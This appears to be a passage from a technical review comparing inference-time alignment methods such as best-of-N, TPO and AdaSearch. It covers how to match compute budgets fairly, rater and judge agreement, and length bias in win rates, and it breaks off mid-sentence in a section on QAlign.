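Several people should rate each pair, or at least a random portion of the pairs, so that the researcher can measure disagreement. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a reranking method that avoids divisive responses, reports that human ratings of the candidates varied substantially even before any selection. This disagreement also limits how well a judge can do. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular response. Two raters then agree 58% of the time, and a judge that always picks the popular response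 agrees with a single rater 70% of the time. No judge could do better on those pairs, although 70% might look poor by itself.

The report should give the agreement among raters next to the agreement between raters and judge, and the share of pairs on which the raters were split. Averaging each pair's ratings before calculating the win rate preserves information about these splits, whereas a majority vote counts a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict.

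To check the judge, people should rate a random subset of the test pairs without seeing its verdicts. Rating only the pairs on which two judges disagree would miss every error that the judges share. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, one author labelled all 252 responses on which two judges disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict or which model had produced the response. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek matched the human label on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. Those verdicts accepted or rejected single answers, which is usually easier than choosing between two acceptable ones. A preference test could use the same sampling plan, but with several independent raters instead of one.

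## How can methods with different compute budgets be compared fairly?

Suppose a careful human study finds that people prefer a search method's notes to those from best-of-16 in 60% of comparisons, but the search method used three times as much computation. Best-of-48 would have used about the same amount as the search method, and people might have liked its notes just as well. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computation each method used, and the usual measures of computation can differ by a large factor.

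### What to count

A method's compute includes everything it does between receiving the prompt and returning the response, including work on text it discards. Some computation also happens before the first prompt.

| Cost | What it covers | How researchers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | The returned response and every discarded draft, block and branch | Counting only the returned text |
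| Prompt processing | Reading the prompt, and rereading it with a draft before each critique or rewrite | Counting only output |
| Critiques | Comments the model writes on its own drafts | Counting only drafts |
| Scorer calls | Every pass through a reward model or prefix scorer | Treating the scorer as free |
| Memory | The weights of every model in use, plus stored data for each unfinished response | Reporting only arithmetic |
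| Sequential steps | Steps that can't start until an earlier one finishes | Reporting only totals |
| Tuning | Every setting anyone tried | Reporting only the final run |
| Training | Reward models, prefix scorers and retrained generators | Treating them as already paid for |

A search method can use most of its compute on text it discards. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Inference Scaling Laws* that Monte Carlo tree search often generates dozens of times more tokens than simpler methods, because it generates many branches only to estimate which other branches look promising.

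A method's compute budget should include any judge model the method uses, but not the evaluator, which runs only in the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tokens of judge models out of its budgets. Some of those judges graded answers, which is an evaluator's job, but another ended a run when three submissions in a row had the same meaning. Anyone offering users a method with that stopping rule would have to run the judge too, so a comparison of methods should count its tokens.

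### A ledger for best-of-16

Running a model on one token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. This rule leaves out attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) gives estimates that fit the rule. For a 128-token input, the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, a programming model, takes an estimated 1.69 trillion FLOPs and the 70-billion version takes 17.6 trillion, or about 1.9 and 2.0 FLOPs per parameter per token.

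An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion FLOPs per token. Suppose a generator and a reward model, each this size, run best-of-16 on a 200-token prompt, with 500 tokens per response. One PFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

| Step | Tokens | PFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the prompt once | 200 | 0.003 |
| Generator writes 16 responses | 8,000 | 0.128 |
| Reward model reads the prompt and a response, 16 times | 11,200 | 0.179 |
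| **Total** | **19,400** | **0.310** |

A single sample takes 700 tokens, or 0.011 PFLOPs. Best-of-16 needs 28 times as much arithmetic, rather than 16 times. Scoring accounts for 58% of the best-of-16 total because the reward model processes the prompt again with every response, whereas the generator processes it once and reuses the stored result. *AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts the prompt once and the output once per sample when converting sampling into a compute budget.

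The total compute depends heavily on the scorer. With a 1-billion-parameter reward model, scoring takes only 0.022 PFLOPs and the total falls to 0.154 PFLOPs, or 14 times the compute for one sample. Two papers could both report "best-of-16" with the same generator and still differ by a factor of two in compute.

### Which unit for which decision?

Critique and revision has a very different pattern of costs. Suppose the same 8-billion-parameter model writes a 500-token draft, then critiques and rewrites it three times, using 200 tokens for each critique and 500 for each rewrite. It generates 2,600 tokens and reads 5,000, because it reads the prompt and the draft before each critique, and reads the critique as well before each rewrite. The prices below are made up for illustration: $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million generated, with the reward model charged at the reading rate.

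| Unit | One sample | Best-of-16 | Three rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete responses written | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Tokens generated | 500 | 8,000 | 2,600 |
| Tokens generated or read | 700 | 19,400 | 7,600 |
| PFLOPs | 0.011 | 0.310 | 0.122 |
| Passes in sequence, roughly | 500 | 500 | 2,600 |
| Price (US cents) | 0.22 | 4.34 | 1.54 |

The fair baseline for the revision method depends on the unit used to measure the budget. It is best-of-4 when counting complete responses, best-of-6 when counting FLOPs, and best-of-5 when comparing price. If the budget is the user's waiting time, even best-of-16 favors the revision method, because a GPU can generate the 16 responses in parallel and finish long before the third rewrite.

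| Unit | Decision it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Planning a run before it starts | Ignores length, scoring and partial responses |
| Tokens | Comparing methods that use the same model throughout | A token costs the same in a small model as in a large one |
| FLOPs | Comparing algorithms independently of hardware | Assumes that the hardware is always fully used |
| Elapsed time | Deciding whether users will wait | Applies only to one machine and workload |
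| Price | Choosing between methods behind a commercial interface | Changes with the provider and the date |

Researchers haven't settled on a unit for comparing compute budgets. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, recommend tokens as the most complete single measure because they track both waiting time and money. Tokens suit their experiments, which usually run a single commercial model, but are a poor measure for a reward-guided method whose scorer is much smaller or larger than its generator. *AgentTTS* uses FLOPs, and notes that researchers tend to care about compute while consumers care about price.

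Methods that use equal FLOPs can take different amounts of time, even with ordinary sampling. Hassid and colleagues timed four sizes of Code Llama on a machine with eight GPUs, choosing the batch size that suited each model. The 34-billion-parameter model used 5.1 times as many FLOPs as the 7-billion-parameter model but took 7.6 times as long. The smaller model can therefore generate five responses for each one from the larger model if FLOPs are matched, or seven if time is matched.

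Researchers should match budgets in the unit that fits their claim and report the budgets in other units too. A claim that a new algorithm uses computation more efficiently should be tested at matched FLOPs. If search wins that comparison but takes five times as long, the result still supports the claim, but it doesn't help a person waiting for a reply.

### Why scoring takes so little time

Scoring accounts for 58% of the arithmetic in the ledger, but generation took 96.5% to 99.7% of the elapsed time when Zou and colleagues timed DARC, their reranking method, on 50 prompts. They used a generator and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each, and a single GPU with 32 GB of memory.

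Most of the difference arises because a generator must produce tokens one at a time, so a 500-token response takes 500 passes through the model. On each pass, the GPU spends most of its time fetching all 8 billion weights from memory, because it does only a little arithmetic with each one. Generating 16 responses in parallel takes little longer than generating one because each fetch is shared among 16 tokens. The reward model receives finished text, so it can process every token of a response in a single pass and use each fetched weight hundreds of times. Hassid and colleagues likewise note that ranking finished programs by their likelihood is much faster than writing them.

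DARC also scores reworded versions of each response, to see how far the score moves when the meaning stays the same. The timings for different numbers of rewordings were:

| Reworded versions per response | Total time (seconds) | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.49 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 9.64 | 98.1% |
| 8 | 9.68 | 97.6% |
| 16 | 9.82 | 96.5% |

Eight rewordings added 2% to the time. By the earlier FLOP count, they would raise scoring from 0.179 to 1.61 PFLOPs and the total from 0.31 to 1.74 PFLOPs, even without counting the compute needed to produce them. Best-of-90 would use about the same number of FLOPs. So a fair comparison for a method like DARC is best-of-16 if the budget is time, and best-of-90 if it is FLOPs.

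The reported scoring times look too short, though. With no rewordings, they leave about 0.03 seconds for scoring. Responses in the main experiments averaged close to the 320-token limit. Scoring 16 responses of that length takes about 0.08 PFLOPs, so finishing in 0.03 seconds would require nearly 3 PFLOPs per second, several times what one GPU of that size is likely to manage. Scoring the responses in parallel can't explain all of that difference. The responses in the timing test may have been shorter, or the timer may have missed some of the GPU's work.

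If the scorer were slower, running at 0.1 PFLOPs per second, scoring the 16 responses once would take 0.8 seconds, and generation would still take 92% of the time. But scoring eight rewordings of each response would add 6.6 seconds, rather than the 0.2 seconds Zou and colleagues report. It's therefore fairly safe to say that generation takes most of the time in ordinary reranking with a reward model of similar size, but the claim that a lot of extra scoring adds almost no time needs another measurement.

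Generating responses side by side also takes memory. Two 8-billion-parameter models stored at 16 bits per parameter occupy about 32 GB before generation starts, and each unfinished response needs some more. On a busy server, the other 15 responses take up memory that could have gone to other users. The person who sent the prompt hardly notices this, but whoever runs the server needs more machines.

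### Comparing whole curves

Which method does better can depend on the compute budget, so testing at only one budget can mislead. Wu and colleagues compared two sizes of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, at equal FLOP budgets. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the 34-billion-parameter one until the budget allowed 128 samples from the smaller model.

They state the general problem as choosing the settings that give the lowest error for a fixed number of FLOPs. For a preference test, the equivalent is:

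quality at budget B = highest win rate among the settings that cost B or less

Plotting this for search and for best-of-N gives two curves. Here are invented win rates against a common opponent, one sample from the reference model, with the budgets taken from the ledger's formula:

| Budget (PFLOPs) | Largest N that fits | Best-of-N at exactly that N | Best-of-N at any N that fits | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
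| 0.08 | 4 | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| 0.16 | 8 | 68% | 68% | 69% |
| 0.31 | 16 | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| 0.62 | 32 | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| 1.23 | 64 | 66% | 72% | 71% |

At 0.08 PFLOPs, search leads best-of-N by four points. Best-of-N overtakes it somewhere between 0.16 and 0.31 PFLOPs and stays slightly ahead after that. Search is therefore worth using only when a company's compute budget per prompt is small.

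The curves also show how much compute each method needs to reach a given quality. To reach 66%, search needs 0.08 PFLOPs or less, while best-of-N needs between 0.08 and 0.16. To reach 72%, best-of-N needs 0.31, and search doesn't reach it at any budget in the table. Published results often take this form. Hassid and colleagues found that the two smaller Code Llama models reached 60% on HumanEval, the programming test, in a quarter of the time the larger ones needed. A saving like this matters more to most users than a two-point difference in win rate, but it can be calculated only when both methods reach the target.

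The researcher has to choose the settings for each budget on tuning prompts that are separate from the test prompts. This means finding the best N, beam width or block length that fits each budget, then running each method once with those settings on the test prompts.

Tuning best-of-N takes little compute because one pool of responses can be used to test every N up to the pool's size. Hassid and colleagues estimate their reranking curves from a single pool, using what amounts to the subset-averaging formula applied to correct answers. By the ledger's accounting, a pool of 64 scored responses for each of 200 tuning prompts takes 246 PFLOPs. Trying 20 settings of a search method that uses 0.31 PFLOPs per prompt takes 1,242 PFLOPs on the same prompts, because each setting needs a fresh run. These figures exclude the evaluator, which may cost more than the compute in either case if it's a group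 of people.

The crossing point is also an estimate. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, about the size of the gaps between the curves after they cross. To measure the uncertainty in the crossing point, the researcher can bootstrap whole prompts, recomputing both curves and recording where they cross each time. If the crossing point varies from one end of the budget range to the other, the data don't support choosing a method by budget. The researcher should also compare search with best-of-N directly at two or three budgets, including one on each side of the crossing, because win rates against a common opponent can rank the methods differently from a direct comparison.

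### A budget is a ceiling

In the last row of the table, search wins 71%, best-of-64 wins 66% with the same compute, and best-of-16 wins 72% with a quarter of that compute. Reporting only the first two results would show search five points ahead at equal compute. But nobody who knew the best-of-16 result would run best-of-64, so beating best-of-64 is not evidence in favor of search.

Best-of-N should be allowed any N up to the budget. This matters most when the reward model is poor. In the GSM8K experiment with the OASST scorer, Qwen did best at N = 1, so requiring 256 samples would have unfairly favored almost any competing method.

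The rule that more samples are always better comes from tests with correct answers. Hassid and colleagues give each model as many samples as the budget allows, which can't lower its score on their main measure because they count a problem as solved if any sample passes the tests. But a reward model has to pick one response, and it can pick a worse one when it has more to choose from. Other ways of combining samples can also give worse results with more samples. In *AgentTTS*, a model merged its own samples into one answer, and on a question-answering task the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 did best with 10 samples and gained nothing reliable from more.

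Search can also use a narrower beam than the budget allows, since a beam of four may beat a beam of 16. For both reranking and search, this applies only to an N or a beam width that someone could have picked in advance from the tuning prompts.

### What budget studies have found

Wang and colleagues argued for budget-aware evaluation in 2024, when researchers were proposing many elaborate reasoning methods for language models. Most papers compared a method that called the model many times with a baseline that called it once or a few times. Wang and colleagues reran several of these methods against self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independent samples, with limits of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question.

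In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered, read one another's answers and answered again over three rounds, for a total of 18 queries. Reflexion made up to ten attempts, with nine reflections in between. Given a similar budget, self-consistency usually beat both on five datasets of 100 questions each, except on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, where it did about as well as the others. Increasing debate's budget eventually made little difference, and its answers became less varied with each round, so the copies were more likely to agree on a wrong one. Debate compared even less well when the budget was measured in tokens instead of queries, because each copy had to read everything said before in every round.

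In the Game of 24, a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, tree search clearly beat self-consistency with the stronger GPT-4 but lost by a wide margin with GPT-3.5. The choice of scorer also greatly affected the price. When GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, the method solved 72 of 100 puzzles for $33.53 at August 2023 prices. Using GPT-4 for both jobs solved 76 and cost $159.87. The four extra puzzles cost about $32 each, compared with 47 cents each for the first 72, and a difference of four in 100 could easily be chance.

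McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, provide much more recent evidence. In their main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 worked on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They plotted scores against tokens used and compared the results with budgets that evaluators typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
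|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Although the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, the spread between benchmarks is wide enough to show that a budget ample for one kind of task can be far too small for another. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets and comparing models at matched budgets within a wide shared range, and this advice also applies to decoding methods.

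They also compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting it across ten short ones. The ten short attempts began to do better at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Splitting the tokens helps once each attempt has enough to make useful progress, and a hard mathematics problem requires many. Writing a note to a neighbour presumably requires far fewer.

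Both studies mainly concern tasks with checkable answers, which also affects how success is counted. McFadyen and colleagues count ten attempts as a success if any one of them succeeds. On HealthBench, where a judge model grades responses against criteria written by doctors, this raised the success rate from 50% to 78% at the full budget. They checked that unreliable grading didn't cause the gain. But a method that returns one response would have to pick the good one out of ten without seeing the grades.

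Hassid and colleagues found that whether a small model beats a larger one on the same compute budget can depend on how the final program is chosen. When tests could identify a working program, many samples from the small model beat one from the large model. When programs were ranked by likelihood instead, the small model's top-ranked program did worse than greedy decoding from a larger model. Preference tasks are like the second case, since no test identifies the response people will like.

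In McFadyen and colleagues' study, models could keep submitting new answers without feedback, and the main analysis credited the best one. In a further check, crediting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, because models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A critique-and-revision method that always returns its last draft may well have the same problem, and more rounds would then use more compute and give people a worse note.

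### Budgets that vary from prompt to prompt

Some methods use more or less compute depending on their results so far. Rewind-and-repeat, for example, draws samples until one passes the reward threshold, so there is no upper limit on how many it draws. If one sample in 16 passes, it draws 16 on average, but 11 or fewer for half of all prompts and 47 or more for one in 20.

In practice there would be a limit, say 32 samples, and the method would return the highest-scoring one if none passes. The average then falls to 14 samples, and for 13% of prompts none of the 32 passes. A fair test compares this method with both best-of-14, which uses the same number of samples on average, and best-of-32, which uses the same maximum. The average matters to a company that pays for total computation, while the maximum matters to someone who has promised a reply within ten seconds or has to reserve memory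 in advance. If the method beats best-of-14 but loses to best-of-32, it's useful to the company but may not help someone with a fixed time or memory limit.

The worst case is much worse when measured in elapsed time, because whether the method draws another sample depends on the score of the last one. Drawing 32 samples of 500 tokens one after another takes 16,000 sequential steps, compared with 500 for best-of-32. Drawing them in batches of eight cuts this to 2,000, but some of the last batch is wasted and should count toward the budget.

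The average compute also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a method uses 4 samples on easy prompts and 28 on hard ones. If half the test prompts are hard, the average is 16 samples. If only a tenth of real users' prompts are hard, the average in use is 6.4. The matched baseline would then be best-of-16 in the test but best-of-6 in use, so the researcher should report the compute used on each type of prompt as well as the overall average.

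A stopping rule must use only information that will be available when the method is deployed. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion depended heavily on being told when it had reached the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. In a preference test, the equivalent mistake would be to stop as soon as the evaluator likes a response. The decision to stop can depend only on the scorer's output, and if a separate model predicts how hard each prompt is, its computation counts toward the budget too.

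### One-off training

Training costs the same however many prompts follow, so whether it's worthwhile depends on how many there will be:

break-even prompts = one-off cost / saving per prompt

The DPO training of the 8-billion-parameter TÜLU 3 model took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If people like one response from the trained model as much as they like the best-of-16 response from the untrained one, using the trained model saves 0.299 PFLOPs per prompt, which offsets the training compute after about 58,500 prompts. A service that handles a million prompts a day would reach that number in under an hour and a half, but an experiment on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would not reach it.

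That calculation assumes equal quality. If the trained model only matches best-of-4, which uses 0.08 PFLOPs, it saves 0.069 PFLOPs per prompt and the break-even point rises sharply to about 254,000 prompts. The preference curve therefore has to be measured first, because it shows which N the trained model matches.

Search also uses compute for one-off training, which takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, three times as much as running the model. Training an 8-billion-parameter prefix scorer once through 100,000 examples of 700 tokens would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If the scorer let a block-level method match best-of-16 with half the compute, the savings would equal the training compute after about 22,000 prompts. A reward model that someone else has published requires no training compute from its user, but researchers who compare a method that relies on one with a method that doesn't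 should disclose this difference.

These figures count only arithmetic. In GPU hours, DPO probably breaks even sooner, because training processes whole responses at once, as scoring does, and so uses the hardware more fully than generation. Failed training runs delay the break-even point, as does a new reference model, because DPO training then has to be repeated. A separate reward model can often be reused with the new generator, although someone would have to check that it still picks responses people like.

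## What do the published comparisons show?

Several search methods beat best-of-N in published comparisons. Automatic evaluators made nearly all the judgements, which were often about safety or correctness. The studies matched compute budgets in different ways or not at all. Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) comes closest to testing preference, so its evidence deserves the most scrutiny.

### How TPO works

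Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, combine best-of-N with critique and revision. For the note about the barking dog, the steps would be:

1. Sample five notes and score each with a reward model.
2. Give the language model the highest- and lowest-scoring notes so far, and have it write a critique explaining why one is better.
3. Have it turn the critique into instructions for improving the best note.
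4. Have it write five new notes that follow the instructions, and score them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the highest-scoring note from any round.

With no rounds of revision, the method is best-of-5. The usual setting has two rounds, so it samples 15 responses and writes two critiques and two sets of instructions. This takes seven steps in sequence, one for the first drafts and three for each round, which needs a critique, then instructions, then new drafts.

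In TPO, the reward model only ranks the drafts, and the language model has to infer why one scored higher. The method therefore depends on how well the language model can analyze its own drafts. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average score of the new drafts fell from round to round, which Li and colleagues attribute to weak instruction following. The returned response can't score lower as rounds are added, because the method keeps the best earlier draft. But with a model this weak, the revisions may use compute without improving on the first five samples.

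A later variant, *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025), has the model weigh several candidates in words and merge them into one answer before the critique. Its loop also steers answers towards higher reward-model scores, so it needs the same tests as TPO.

### TPO against best-of-30 and best-of-60

For the comparison with best-of-N, a GPT-4 judge chose between TPO's response and the best of 30 or 60 samples. Li and colleagues published the paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2025, with the same main claims in the abstract as in the January preprint. The preprint's text gives average win rates, and the conference slides by Li and colleagues give one for each prompt set. The intervals below are calculated from those rates, treating every outcome as a win or a loss and assuming 100 prompts from each set:

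| Prompts | Against best-of-30 | 95% interval | Against best-of-60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.0% | 51% to 71% | 59.3% | 50% to 69% |
| Arena-Hard | 60.3% | 51% to 70% | 53.5% | 44% to 63% |
| HH-RLHF | 74.2% | 66% to 83% | 59.7% | 50% to 69% |
| **Average** | **65.2%** | **60% to 71%** | **57.5%** | **52% to 63%** |

Search clearly beats best-of-30. It probably beats best-of-60 on average too, but its Arena-Hard result against best-of-60 is also compatible with a moderate loss.

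These intervals may be too narrow or too wide. The preprint's wording could mean 100 prompts in total, and then the interval for the average against best-of-60 would run from 48% to 67% and no longer exclude a tie. But a rate such as 60.3% can't come from 100 single verdicts, even with ties counted as half. The judge may have given probabilities instead, which would make the intervals somewhat narrower.

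Under the Bradley-Terry model, TPO's win rates of 65.2% against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60 imply that best-of-60 beats best-of-30 about 58% of the time. If doubling N again helped as much, best-of-120 would be level with TPO. This is a rough guess, because the two win rates are noisy and further samples may stop helping.

### What the 15 samples cost

Li and colleagues point out that TPO wins with only 15 samples. That count leaves out the critiques and instructions, and the text that the model has to read before writing them. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter generator works with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The prompt has 200 tokens, each response 500, each critique 250 and each set of instructions 400. If the model reads the prompt and the relevant drafts and comments at each step, the approximate totals are:

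| | TPO, two rounds | Best-of-30 | Best-of-60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Tokens generated | 8,800 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens the generator reads | 7,700 | 200 | 200 |
| PFLOPs, including scoring | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Tokens generated in sequence | 2,800 | 500 | 500 |

Best-of-30 is about the right baseline at matched FLOPs, even though it draws twice as many samples as TPO. TPO beat it comfortably, and also beat best-of-60 with about half the FLOPs. TPO would compare less favorably on waiting time, because it has to generate 5.6 times as many tokens one after another.

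More rounds can substitute for more samples per round. Two rounds with 15 samples each got about the same reward score as four rounds with five each. Counting the first set of drafts, the two-round setup generates 45 responses and the four-round setup only 25, but four rounds take 13 sequential steps instead of seven. Every model that improved gained the most in the first round.

### How much of TPO's gain is length?

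On AlpacaEval 2, TPO raised the raw win rate much more than the length-controlled one. The opponent here is GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model and setting | Raw win rate, before and after | Length-controlled, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B SFT, two rounds of five | 16.8%, 40.5% | 27.8%, 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B SFT, five rounds of 20 | 16.8%, 55.7% | 27.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, two rounds of five | 34.9%, 48.5% | 36.9%, 39.1% |
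| Mistral Small 22B, two rounds of five | 38.5%, 60.5% | 45.7%, 53.4% |

The SFT model is the version of TÜLU 3 from before preference training. TPO raised its raw win rate by 23.7 points but its length-adjusted rate by only 5.2. The raw rate was lower than the adjusted rate before TPO and higher afterwards, which suggests that TPO changed the model's responses from shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's to longer.

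In one of the published examples of this, the prompt is a question about how to get water in the desert. The highest-scoring draft describes five methods in detail, the lowest-scoring one is a single sentence, and the critique praises the first for being comprehensive. The instructions that follow are to add case studies, limitations, extra tips and references. The new response keeps all five methods and adds an example to each.

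Another prompt is about animation software, with instructions to include pros and cons, prices, system requirements and a conclusion. The revised answer adds a starting price of $25 a month for one program. Such details are useful if they're right, but a reward model whose only input is the text can't verify the price.

Length also affects the comparison between TPO and training. Li and colleagues trained a DPO version of the same 70B model with the same reward model that guides TPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the SFT model with TPO had a raw win rate of 40.5%, compared with 23.1% for the DPO model. After the length adjustment, the rates were 33.0% and 32.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta trained on preferences, had an adjusted rate of 36.9% without TPO. The SFT model overtook it only with five rounds of 20 samples, or 120 responses per prompt.

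Li and colleagues don't report length-controlled rates for the tests against best-of-30 and best-of-60. Best-of-N can also favour long responses, so adjusting for length might reduce TPO's lead by less than it reduced the gain over a single response. But TPO's 7.5-point lead over best-of-60 is small enough that length could still explain it. Adjusting those verdicts for length would be the most useful next step, and it wouldn't require new responses.

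TPO also helped on tasks where a longer response isn't inherently better. On MATH-500, the SFT model's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 71.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's rose from 66.4% to 71.6%. On XSTest, the SFT model correctly refused or complied in 90.4% of its responses, up from 87.8%, as scored by a separate classifier.

These benchmark results don't include a best-of-15 baseline, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the critiques. The comparison with DPO also lacks this baseline, since the DPO model returned a single response.

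### Who scored TPO's responses?

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 judged TPO's win rates against best-of-N, but the main benchmark tables give average reward from FsfairX, the reward model that steered most of the runs. With FsfairX steering, the SFT model's average score rose from −4.1 to −0.6, which mainly confirms that the search increased the reward it was optimizing. FsfairX also scored the responses to the BeaverTails safety prompts.

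In one partly independent check, the TÜLU 3 reward model guided the search and FsfairX only scored the results. The average score reached 0.1, higher than when FsfairX did both. TPO's gain therefore doesn't come only from the quirks of one reward model, although the two may both score detailed answers higher.

Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which the model critiqued only the best draft so far, without the worst one for contrast. TPO's reward scores were higher from the second round on, and the simpler version barely helped models that already had preference training. This version resembles the baseline of revision without reward feedback, except that the reward model still chose which draft to revise. Neither a judge nor human raters compared the two methods, so it isn't clear that the contrast produces responses people prefer.

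### A cost per query against a cost paid once

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses 9.3 PFLOPs per query and that DPO training used 72,840 PFLOPs. The ratio is given as below 0.01% in the preprint, but it is about 0.013%, the figure on the slides. DPO training happens only once, so TPO's total compute would exceed it after about 7,800 queries, not counting the compute the DPO model uses to generate each response.

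The 9.3 PFLOPs are well above the 2.5 in the earlier table because Li and colleagues allow for contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. The training figure also assumes texts of the maximum length, and apparently leaves out the compute used to sample responses for the training pairs. DPO used five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. If each response were 500 tokens long, generating them would take another 22,400 PFLOPs and raise the break-even point to about 10,200 queries.

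TPO therefore makes sense for someone who needs a few thousand responses tuned to a new reward model, or who can't retrain the generator. A busy service would quickly pass 10,000 queries and then need evidence that people prefer TPO's responses to the trained model's.

### Adaptive blockwise search

Quamar and colleagues compare their method, AdaSearch, with best-of-N on more even terms. AdaSearch writes a response in four blocks of 32 tokens. It samples 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the others, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate each time. This takes 120 candidate blocks, or 3,840 tokens, the same as 30 complete responses of 128 tokens.

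AdaSearch generates more than half its candidates early in the response because reward scores vary most there. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, the variance of the scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. But early scores are also the least reliable predictors of the final score. The correlation between a partial response's score and the finished response's score was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three.

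Quamar and colleagues tested eight language models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts per dataset. GPT-4.1 compared each method's responses with single responses from the same model. Averaged over the eight models, the win rates were:

| Prompts | Best-of-30 | 30 candidates for every block | More candidates early |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
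| IMDb film reviews | 80.8% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | 55.1% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Scoring in blocks, without the new schedule, accounted for 73% to 86% of the gain over best-of-30. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* described the even version of this block-level method in 2023, and the new schedule added only one or two points to it. With 300 prompts, a gap that small between two schedules is within chance for any one model, though it is more believable because it appeared on all four datasets. On GSM8K, however, drawing more candidates late gave the best result for two of the models.

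TreeBoN, a tree search from 2024, also prunes unfinished responses by reward. Quamar and colleagues compared a version that keeps the same number of unfinished responses throughout with one that keeps more of them early. On HH-RLHF prompts, the second version's win rate against single responses was 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points higher across four models. This is better evidence for the schedule than the averages above, but it comes from the same judge and prompt set.

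The judge's instructions limit what we can conclude about preference from these results. On HH-RLHF and HarmfulQA, GPT-4.1 had to choose the more harmless response and ignore everything else. On IMDb it chose the more positive review. On GSM8K it had to favour correct answers and, among those, longer and more detailed solutions. It could not declare a tie. Quamar and colleagues shuffled the order and repeated each judgement three times, which addresses position bias but not the choice of prompts.

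The harmlessness instruction also explains why Pythia 6.9B did so well against Llama 405B, a much stronger model more than 50 times its size. Pythia won 41% of comparisons unaided and 71% with AdaSearch. People who wanted useful answers would almost certainly not prefer Pythia so often. Best-of-30 lowered the win rate against Llama 405B for four of the eight models, even though it beat all eight models' single responses in direct comparisons on the same dataset.

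The GSM8K numbers also look odd because AdaSearch won only 19% of comparisons for Pythia and 40% for Llama 2 7B, supposedly against one response from the same model. Taken literally, these rates mean that the search made both models' responses worse. Quamar and colleagues attribute the low rates to weak reasoning, but that would explain low accuracy better than low win rates against an equally weak model. The GSM8K row should therefore carry less weight than the others.

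A check on DeepSeek 7B raises doubts about what improved the HarmfulQA responses. The even block-level search had an average reward of 0.20, slightly below best-of-30's 0.21, yet it won 86.7% of comparisons with single responses, while best-of-30 won 78.0%. Its text was much more predictable to another language model, with a perplexity of 10.6 compared with 34.8 for best-of-30. The judge's preferences may reflect a quality that the reward model doesn't measure, or generating in blocks may have changed the text regardless of the scores. Picking blocks at random would distinguish these explanations.

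AdaSearch and best-of-30 have the same budget of generated tokens, but AdaSearch scores 120 partial responses while best-of-30 scores 30 complete ones. This difference hardly matters for the safety prompts, because the scorer is tiny compared with the generator. On GSM8K, the scorer has 7 billion parameters, so AdaSearch would take about 1.8 times the FLOPs of best-of-30, assuming a 100-token prompt and no reuse of stored results.

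The comparison with DPO also favours search. For a Llama model, AdaSearch won 78.7% of comparisons and DPO won 72.3%, but for a Mistral model the gap was 1.3 points. Quamar and colleagues trained their DPO models for only a quarter of one pass through the data.

### QAlign

In QAlign's chain of rewrites, β sets a fixed limit on how strongly the reward counts. Faria and Smith explain why this limit should help by estimating which reward-tilted distribution best-of-n resembles. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the matching β is approximately

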